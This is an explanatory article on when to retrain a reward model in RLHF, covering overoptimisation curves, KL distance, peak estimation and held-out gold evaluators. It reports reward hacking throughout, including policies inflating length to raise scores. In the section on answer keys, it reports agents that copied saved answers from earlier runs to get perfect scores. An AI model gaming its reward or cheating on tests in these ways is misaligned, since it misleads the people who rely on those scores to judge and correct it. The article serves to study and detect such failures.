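# Using a held-out gold evaluator to decide when to retrain a reward model

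## Why a reward model stops being a good guide during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks that nobody can write a scoring rule for, such as summarising a long post or explaining something clearly. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score any answer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

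A reward model saves a great deal of labour because it can score millions of answers that no person will ever read. But developers fit it to one set of answers, and training then changes the answers the policy gives. After enough training, the score can keep rising even when people would judge that the answers had stopped improving or had become worse. One remedy is to refresh the reward model by collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retraining on them. A refresh costs money and interrupts the run, so somebody has to decide when to do it.

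### The training loop

The policy starts as a model already trained to imitate human-written examples. It writes two or more answers to each prompt, and labellers choose between them. The labellers often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between them at 60–75%.

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. The usual link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

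P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, usually by minimising the average of −ln P over the labelled pairs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. In both systems, only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding five points to every score changes none of them. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and anyone comparing two reward models must first put them on one scale.

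In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score that training raises is called the proxy reward. Most developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

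### How far the policy has moved

Departure from the starting point needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For each possible answer, take the natural logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability at the start, then average these logarithms using the probabilities now:

KL = Σ p_now(answer) × ln( p_now(answer) / p_start(answer) )

KL distance is measured in nats and is zero for an unchanged policy. Many papers plot results against its square root, written d.

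Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the policy can give only three answers: a single line, a paragraph or a full page. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, because longer answers usually won the comparisons in its training data. People would score them 0, 1 and 0, because the full page buries the instructions under padding. The people's scores are the gold reward, meaning the score from a more trusted evaluator that training does not optimise.

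| Stage | Line | Paragraph | Page | KL (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 80% | 2.01 | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.15 |

For the middle row, the sum is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.70) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.25) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.37 nats. Most of the late row's 2.01 nats comes from the page, an answer that was rare at the start and is now sixteen times as probable.

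Real distances can be much larger, because an answer runs to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and the log-ratios add up over all of them. Most of the reinforcement learning runs that Coste and colleagues plotted stayed below 150 nats. Their other method, best-of-n, samples n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It reached only about 8.4 nats with 12,500 samples per prompt. The same distance in nats therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

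The drift happens even in a well-tuned run, because raising the proxy reward means moving probability towards answers that score well, and some of the best-scoring answers will be ones the starting policy seldom gave. The labels contain the least information about those answers. If developers draw random pairs from the starting policy in the table, 35% of pairs compare a line with a paragraph, and the reward model correctly learns from them that longer is better. Only 2.5% compare a paragraph with a page, which would show that longer is not always better. A reward model that relies on general features such as length, rather than a separate score for each answer, will fit the 35% and wrongly prefer pages to paragraphs. Machine learning researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model must handle no longer resemble the data it learned from.

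The same arithmetic explains why refreshing the reward model can help. Among random pairs from the late policy, 24% compare a paragraph-length response with a page-length one. Nearly ten times as many labels are now relevant to the error, because the policy now produces more of the responses that the reward model misjudges.

### When longer answers stop being better

In the table, gold reward doubles and then falls below its starting value, while proxy reward rises throughout. The gold peak is the point where gold reward is highest, and overoptimisation is training past that point. The proxy–gold gap is proxy reward minus gold reward, measured on the same answers and the same scale. It grows from 0.10 to 0.40 to 1.60.

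Length is a useful example partly because it has caused so much trouble. In the reward-model training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. This modest tilt fairly reflects what labellers chose, but an optimiser can keep exploiting it by making answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that growing length accounted for most of the reward gained in three RLHF settings, and traced the bias mainly to the reward models. Stiennon's team had earlier found a similar bias. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the team's reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

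The problem still occurs in current models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers of Qwen3-8B, an open model, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under standard training. A second run with a length control built into the reward reached comparable or better quality at almost the original length, so most of the extra text did not help the reader.

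Long answers are not proof of overoptimisation, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families and scored them with two larger reward models serving as gold. In the setting with the most growth, answers went from 218 to 847 tokens. Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies. The researchers conjecture that the Qwen policies elaborate and the Llama policies pad. A token count cannot distinguish elaboration from padding, which is a good reason to want an evaluator that judges the answer itself.

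A model can also exploit a feature that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The investigators traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI reports that user complaints prompted the first investigation, and that no drop in an evaluation or spike in a training metric had revealed the habit.

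### Overoptimisation and ordinary overfitting

Overoptimisation is related to overfitting but calls for a different check. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model memorises its training examples, so its results improve on those examples and get worse on fresh ones. Both sets of results use the same measure. In overoptimisation, the policy really does get better at scoring well with the reward model, even on fresh prompts, but the score itself is a faulty measure. For example, given a fresh prompt about coffee stains, the policy in the table would again write a full page, and the reward model would give that page a 2.

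The standard defence against overfitting is to score the model on prompts it has not trained on. This will not catch overoptimisation if the same reward model does the scoring, so the evaluator has to change as well as the prompts.

A partial check is to split the preference data in two and train a separate reward model on each half, one for training the policy and the other for testing it. Lambert reproduces a 2022 run of this kind by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test reward model after about 150,000 training samples. The split exposes errors specific to one half of the labels but is less effective at detecting errors common to both. For example, a preference for longer responses throughout the dataset would probably raise both scores together.

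In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They take the score on a finite sample to be the proxy in overfitting. This is a reasonable way to relate overfitting to overoptimization, but Lambert's distinction is more useful to someone running a training job because it indicates what to measure.

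### Where the independent check came from

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran an early version of this check on nine Atari games. They trained agents using a reward model fitted to preferences and hid the real game score from the agents, so the score could serve as an outside test. They then took a reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward kept climbing while the game score plummeted. When labels kept arriving during training, annotators could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared, and the team found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback. This is encouraging evidence for refreshing the reward model, although it comes from Atari games, where the true score is exact and easy to obtain.

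Summaries have no built-in measure of quality, so Stiennon and colleagues relied on human judgements. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that the policies ended up at different KL distances from the starting policy. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by humans. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

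This remains the most direct demonstration, since the judges were people. But the training comparisons alone took thousands of labeller hours, and measuring a whole curve requires many judgements at every point, because the differences between neighbouring points are small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which served as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one, they found the same rise and fall. Because they didn't need human labels, they could take enough measurements to fit formulas to the curves.

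Coste and colleagues later reproduced the pattern qualitatively with open models, and in part of their work flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Gao's team acknowledge that replacing human evaluators with a gold model leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. Their gold model is right by definition, whereas a real evaluator can be wrong.

The terms "proxy" and "gold" are now also used beyond reward models in the strict sense. Many developers train against an AI judge that marks answers by a rubric, which makes the judge's mark the proxy reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol in which a training judge and a stronger gold judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models as the gold judge, for evaluation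 only. An evaluator restricted in this way is held-out, meaning that developers keep it out of reward-model training, policy training and tuning so that its score remains an independent measurement.

### The decision to be made

With a held-out gold evaluator, a developer can catch problems that don't show up in the training reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a search agent whose reward held steady at 0.50 while its accuracy, measured by exact matches with the correct answers, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

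Deciding what justifies retraining is harder. A gap between the proxy and gold scores is not enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so using it to choose the best of any number of samples does no harm. A growing gap is stronger evidence of a problem, but in the wine-stain table the gap quadruples between the first two rows while gold reward doubles, so a developer who stopped there to retrain would have interrupted a run that was still going well.

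Gold reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, yet gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak in the main runs. They credit the KL penalty for this plateau. Training further on such a plateau wastes computing time but does little damage by the gold measure, so retraining the reward model is justified only if the new model would let gold reward start rising again.

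Gold reward sometimes rises only briefly after the reward model is retrained. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, without the expert's written comments. The policy overoptimised it within 200 training steps. Fresh data brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but the policy overoptimised the updated version just as quickly on every iteration. Each update therefore allowed fewer than 200 steps of useful training. Whether that is worth a batch of labels depends on what the labels cost and how much gold reward those steps add.

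A refresh is worthwhile when the policy would gain enough extra gold reward from a retrained reward model, compared with continuing on the old one, to justify the new labels, the retraining and the delay. A developer who refreshes too early pays for labels while the old reward model can still improve the policy, and collects them on answers that have not yet drifted far enough to show its mistakes. Refreshing too late wastes computing time on making the policy worse, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier saved copy. Because gold scores are noisy, a person watching them during an expensive run can usually find a reason to wait for one more measurement. It therefore helps to set a trigger in advance, which is a rule that turns the measurements into a decision to stop and refresh.

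## Estimating how far a reward model can be optimised

A rough estimate of where the gold peak will fall, made before a run begins, helps a developer decide how often to collect gold scores, how many saved copies of the policy to keep, and whether the reward model is worth training against at all. The usual starting point is a pair of formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their curves of gold reward against distance. The formulas describe the shape of those curves well, but they are much less useful for predicting where a new run will peak unless the developer already has gold scores from that run or a very similar one.

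### The two formulas

The policy in most of these experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the prompts were general instructions of the kind people give an assistant. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team kept back a tenth of them to test the proxies. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels had none of the disagreement that human labels have.

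The team optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except when studying the penalty itself. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average answer.

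With R for gold reward and d for the square root of the KL distance, the formulas are:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Each method has its own α and β. The team found both forms by trying candidates on their data, not by deriving them from a theory.

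For best-of-n, nobody has to measure the distance, because a formula gives it:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This expression comes from ranking the starting policy's answers from 0 to 1 by proxy score. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers has a rank with density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the expression above. As a quick way to remember it, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares keeping the best of n to drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give ln n nats. The exact figure is slightly lower.

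*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, its distance from the original model can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, which is usually the case for paragraphs but often not for one-word answers.

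Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to short distances and extrapolating to long ones, but they had already seen the long-distance results when they chose its form. The reinforcement learning formula, which most developers need, is therefore less well tested than the best-of-n formula.

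The reinforcement learning formula also fails close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. The team tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but this extrapolated substantially worse. A power law needed a third coefficient, and its best fits were close to the logarithm. They kept the logarithm, so anyone fitting the formula should give little weight to the first few steps of a run.

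These curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. The paper gives the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, using a small proxy with 12 million parameters to pick the best of n answers. At n = 10, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

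### Does gold reward always rise and then fall?

An answer can win in best-of-n because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. With more samples, overrated answers win more often. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the rise and fall in standard best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, larger samples increasingly favour overrated candidates.

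Other shapes are possible, though. Khalaf and colleagues list four for best-of-n: gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the first step. Their theorem allows at most one turning point. They state it for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad, but it does hold when average gold reward itself turns at most once as answers move up the proxy ranking. (A gold reward of u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰ at rank u produces a best-of-n curve that rises, falls and rises again.)

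A developer can find out which shape applies with a modest pilot, because one pool of answers yields the whole best-of-n curve. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from the starting policy, gets a proxy score and a gold score for each, and sorts them by proxy score from worst to best. The answer in position i would win a random subset of n answers with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

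where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N, with no further sampling. If gold reward falls from the start, the reward model isn't ready to train against. The pilot can't locate the peak of a reinforcement learning run, however, because the two methods use up KL distance at very different rates.

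### Where the peak falls

At the gold peak the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α / 2β

and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that expression is the distance.)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d* = α/β − 1, and therefore

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula makes the bracketed term, α − β ln d*, equal to β, so the peak height is βd*.

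If α = 1.0 and β = 0.4, round numbers chosen for illustration, then α/β − 1 = 1.5 and d* = e^1.5 = 4.48. Gold reward peaks at d*² = 20 nats, where it is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.8 standard deviations above the start. For comparison, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to the ratio α/β. If β drops from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak rises from 20 nats to 41. The same change would raise a best-of-n peak by only about 30% in nats.

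### How much an overshoot costs

The reinforcement learning formula has a convenient property. If x is the current distance as a multiple of the peak distance, so that d = x·d*, then

R = x·d*(α − β ln d* − β ln x) = βd* · x(1 − ln x)

The peak gold reward is βd*, so gold reward as a share of its maximum is x(1 − ln x), whatever α and β are. The last two columns below apply this formula to the illustrative run.

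| d relative to peak (x) | KL relative to peak (x²) | Gold reward, share of maximum | Loss | KL in the example (nats) | Gold reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 5.0 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 12.9 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 24.3 | 1.78 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 28.9 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 45.2 | 1.60 |
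| 2.0 | 4.00 | 61.4% | 38.6% | 80.3 | 1.10 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between the rows for 0.8 and 1.2, KL distance more than doubles, but gold reward stays within about 2% of its maximum. A developer who stops anywhere in that range gets nearly the best policy this reward model can produce.

A flat top also makes the peak hard to see. In the example, the gold score drops by only about 0.03 standard deviations from the peak to x = 1.2, and noise in the evaluation could easily hide a drop that small or produce one by chance. By the time the fall is obvious, the policy is some way past the peak. Fortunately, a small overshoot does little harm. Close to the peak, the loss is about half the square of the overshoot, so going 10% too far lowers the gold score by about 0.5%, and going 20% too far lowers it by about 2%.

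The approximation doesn't hold far from the peak. At twice the peak distance, the policy has lost 39% of its maximum gain, and at 2.7 times it has lost all of it. Stopping at half the peak distance gives up only 15%. At least by this formula, it is therefore safer to underestimate the peak distance when its value is very uncertain.

Developers usually count training steps, not distance. In the runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. In such runs, x is also the number of steps divided by the number at the peak, and training 20% too long lowers the gold score by about 2%. With a KL penalty or a changing learning rate, d would no longer be proportional to steps.

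Overshooting the peak loses more of the gain with best-of-n. The same derivation gives x(2 − x) as the share of the maximum gain, where x is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance. The share lost is therefore (x − 1)², the square of the overshoot, and at twice the peak distance the whole gain is lost.

### What moves the peak

The size of the reward model had the clearest effect. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data constant and found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every reward model size, while β fell as size increased. They take β to reflect mainly the reward model's errors on answers unlike its training data, so a larger reward model would make fewer such errors. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, even a modest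 fall in β allows much more training before the gold score peaks.

Recent work with much larger models also finds that larger reward models give better results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe and the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Training against the smallest raised the reward by making answers longer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies on the verdicts of AI judges and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as gold. Among judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, those larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy improved it further.

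Gao and colleagues found that more preference data also helped, but its effect was less regular, and the coefficients followed no simple formula as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change gold reward, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

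The team suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons could be optimised equally far, regardless of the mixture of model size and data that produced the loss. If so, a developer could estimate the peak from an offline test that takes little compute. Their own evidence was weak, and newer results count against the idea. Raychev and colleagues trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the direct judges reached a higher gold peak. One policy trained on a reasoning judge climbed to 803 on the gold Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still,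 accuracy on a fixed test set looks like a poor guide to how far a reward model can be optimised.

Policy size made little difference to how far the proxy could be optimised when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a pilot on a smaller policy could be useful, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

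At a given distance from the initial policy, gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. The penalised runs also had higher proxy rewards at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The team warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. It does fit the plateau that Wang and colleagues attributed to the penalty, since a policy that has stopped moving will not go far past the point where gold reward peaks.

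### Training without a separate reward model

Around 2023 many developers turned to simpler methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods have no separate proxy score to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that they would overoptimise.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 was the gold evaluator, comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL distance grew, it preferred the models' summaries more often at first, then less often. With loose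 constraints, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did. Policy size seems to have a stronger effect here than in the earlier work, but in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so the two grow together.

In the same study, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Data of this quality can't show which of these two shapes is right, and their predictions differ widely past the peak. At twice the peak distance, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a loss of 39% of the peak gain, while the quadratic in d predicts a loss of all of it. The table above is therefore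 reasonable guidance near the peak but much less reliable in its last rows.

### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

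√min(log M, K)

The largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Picking the best of m answers moves a policy about ln m nats of KL divergence from its starting point, so a policy limited to K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The labels also limit the gain, because a set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about any other answer. If a fraction p of those answers is relevant to the prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues prove both, and show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the applicable limit, even with noisy labels.

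They advise increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Because the growth is logarithmic, doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the budget, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling on gold reward by only 12%.

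To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Using 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, they found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach, either by best-of-n or by a softer reweighting that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. The peak gains were close to linear in √log M, with R² (the share of variation the line explains) between 0.97 and 0.99. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

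The square root itself is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Across this range √log M and log M are nearly linear functions of each other, so it would be hard to distinguish them with ten models per setting. Larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest set to a thousand in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of labels.

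A developer can't calculate a budget in nats from M alone, because nobody knows p. With 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 if p is 1 and 4.6 if p is one in a thousand. The formula is more useful for adjusting a peak already measured, and only for best-of-n or similar methods. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human preferences.

The result implies that buying many more labels of the same kind before a run starts is a slow way to extend it. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good. In a refresh, the pairs come from a policy that has already moved towards high-scoring answers, so the ceiling may not apply.

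### Fitting the curve for a new run

To use the reinforcement learning formula on a new run, someone has to estimate α and β, and this takes gold scores. Dividing the formula by d makes the job easier:

R/d = α − β ln d

The values of R/d should lie on a straight line when plotted against ln d, with intercept α and slope −β. In the illustrative run, gold reward is 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.45 at d = 2, so R/d falls from 1.00 to 0.72. Dividing this fall by ln 2 gives β = 0.4, and the predicted peak is at 20 nats.

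But with only a few hundred answers, the second gold score could easily be wrong by 0.05 standard deviations. If it is too high by that amount, the predicted peak moves to 33 nats, and if it is too low, to 13 nats. Both measurements come from the first 4 nats of the run, and the exponential magnifies their errors. The prediction is much better when the scores extend close to the peak or past it, but it is less needed by then.

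A pilot run that deliberately goes past its peak avoids this problem. It should use the same reward model, algorithm and training settings as the main run. KL divergence, measured in nats, is not comparable across methods, so a limit copied from another paper is almost meaningless. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach both the gains and the later losses. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing either score.

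The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy reward, which may make it a better measure of optimisation. However, Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Straight lines in d fitted poorly, and the other fits were too low at large distances. A developer can therefore roughly forecast gold reward, but has no comparable forecast for the proxy–gold gap.

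One sensible use of an estimated peak is to start measuring more often at half the predicted d, which is a quarter of the predicted KL distance. The formula puts gold reward there at about 85% of its maximum. In the example, even the overestimate of 33 nats would have started closer measurement at about 8 nats, well before the real peak at 20.

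## Choosing a gold evaluator and keeping it independent

Gold scores can show when to retrain only if the gold evaluator correctly judges the answers that the reward model gets wrong. Suppose evaluator A judges 90% of answers correctly but overrates exactly the ones the reward model overrates. Evaluator B judges only 80% correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. As training moves the policy towards overrated answers, A's scores will keep rising along with the reward model's, while B's will level off or fall. B is therefore the better gold evaluator, despite its lower overall accuracy.

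Developers can choose from six main kinds of evaluator. The last column of this table is a rough guide, because the overlap depends on how they built the reward model.

| Gold source | What it judges from | How it usually fails | Errors shared with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels from ordinary raters | A few minutes' reading | Misses mistakes that take longer to find | Many, if similar raters labelled the training data |
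| Expert labels | Specialist knowledge and time to check | Too slow to cover many answers | Few |
| Larger reward model | The same text as the proxy | Rewards length and formatting | Often many |
| Stronger judge from another model family | The answer and written instructions | Gives in to persuasive text, overrates polish | Some, and many if it helped train the proxy |
| Panel of judges | The same as a single judge | Several judges make the same mistake | Slightly fewer than a single judge |
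| Answer key or tests | A final answer or a program's behaviour | Wrong keys, thin tests, leaked answers | Few, unless training uses the same tests |

### Larger reward models and answer keys

Like Gao and colleagues, many researchers use a larger reward model as gold to avoid paying for human judgements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained policies against a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and used the average of two stronger reward models as gold. After several hundred steps, proxy reward exceeded gold reward by about 0.7 standard deviations on a common scale. A gap that large is clear evidence of disagreement, but a small gap would be harder to interpret, because two reward models that both give higher scores for length and formatting will both overrate a policy that overuses them.

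The same researchers have a method that could test for this. They delete one feature from an answer, leave every other character unchanged, and measure how far the score drops. Deleting all the headers, bold text and list markers lowered their proxy's score by 0.485 standard deviations. They used the method to study changes to a reward model, but a developer could run the same test on a candidate gold model. If the candidate's score drops just as far, it is a poor choice for detecting excess formatting.

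Answer keys and tests avoid this problem, since a well-written argument can't change whether a program runs. But they only cover tasks with checkable answers, and developers mostly use reward models for tasks without them. The keys can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite AI agents' prompts to raise their scores, mostly in legal document review. A bug in loading the labels marked some faulty contracts as compliant, so an agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses was marked wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt.

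In another of Wahi's tests, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier runs and copied the answers. They scored 47 out of 47, while the same agent scored 68.1% without that access. The cheating was discovered because one of the 47 answers was a mistake that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score indicates a leak. These systems changed prompts rather than model weights, but a policy in training could exploit the same faults.

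### Judges from other families, alone and in panels

For open-ended answers, many developers use a strong language model as the gold judge and choose one from a different company than the training judge. Using a panel of judges reduces the dependence on any one of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as stating a particular fact, and a training judge decided which criteria an answer met. A gold panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted a criterion as wrongly credited by the training judge only if all three panel members rejected it. This makes the count conservative, since it leaves out any mistake that even one panel member also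 made.

The team compared the panel with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for passes and fails so that a judge can't do well by passing everything. The F1 score for passes combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds, and the score for fails is calculated the same way. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdicts scored just over 80. These scores are in the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders.

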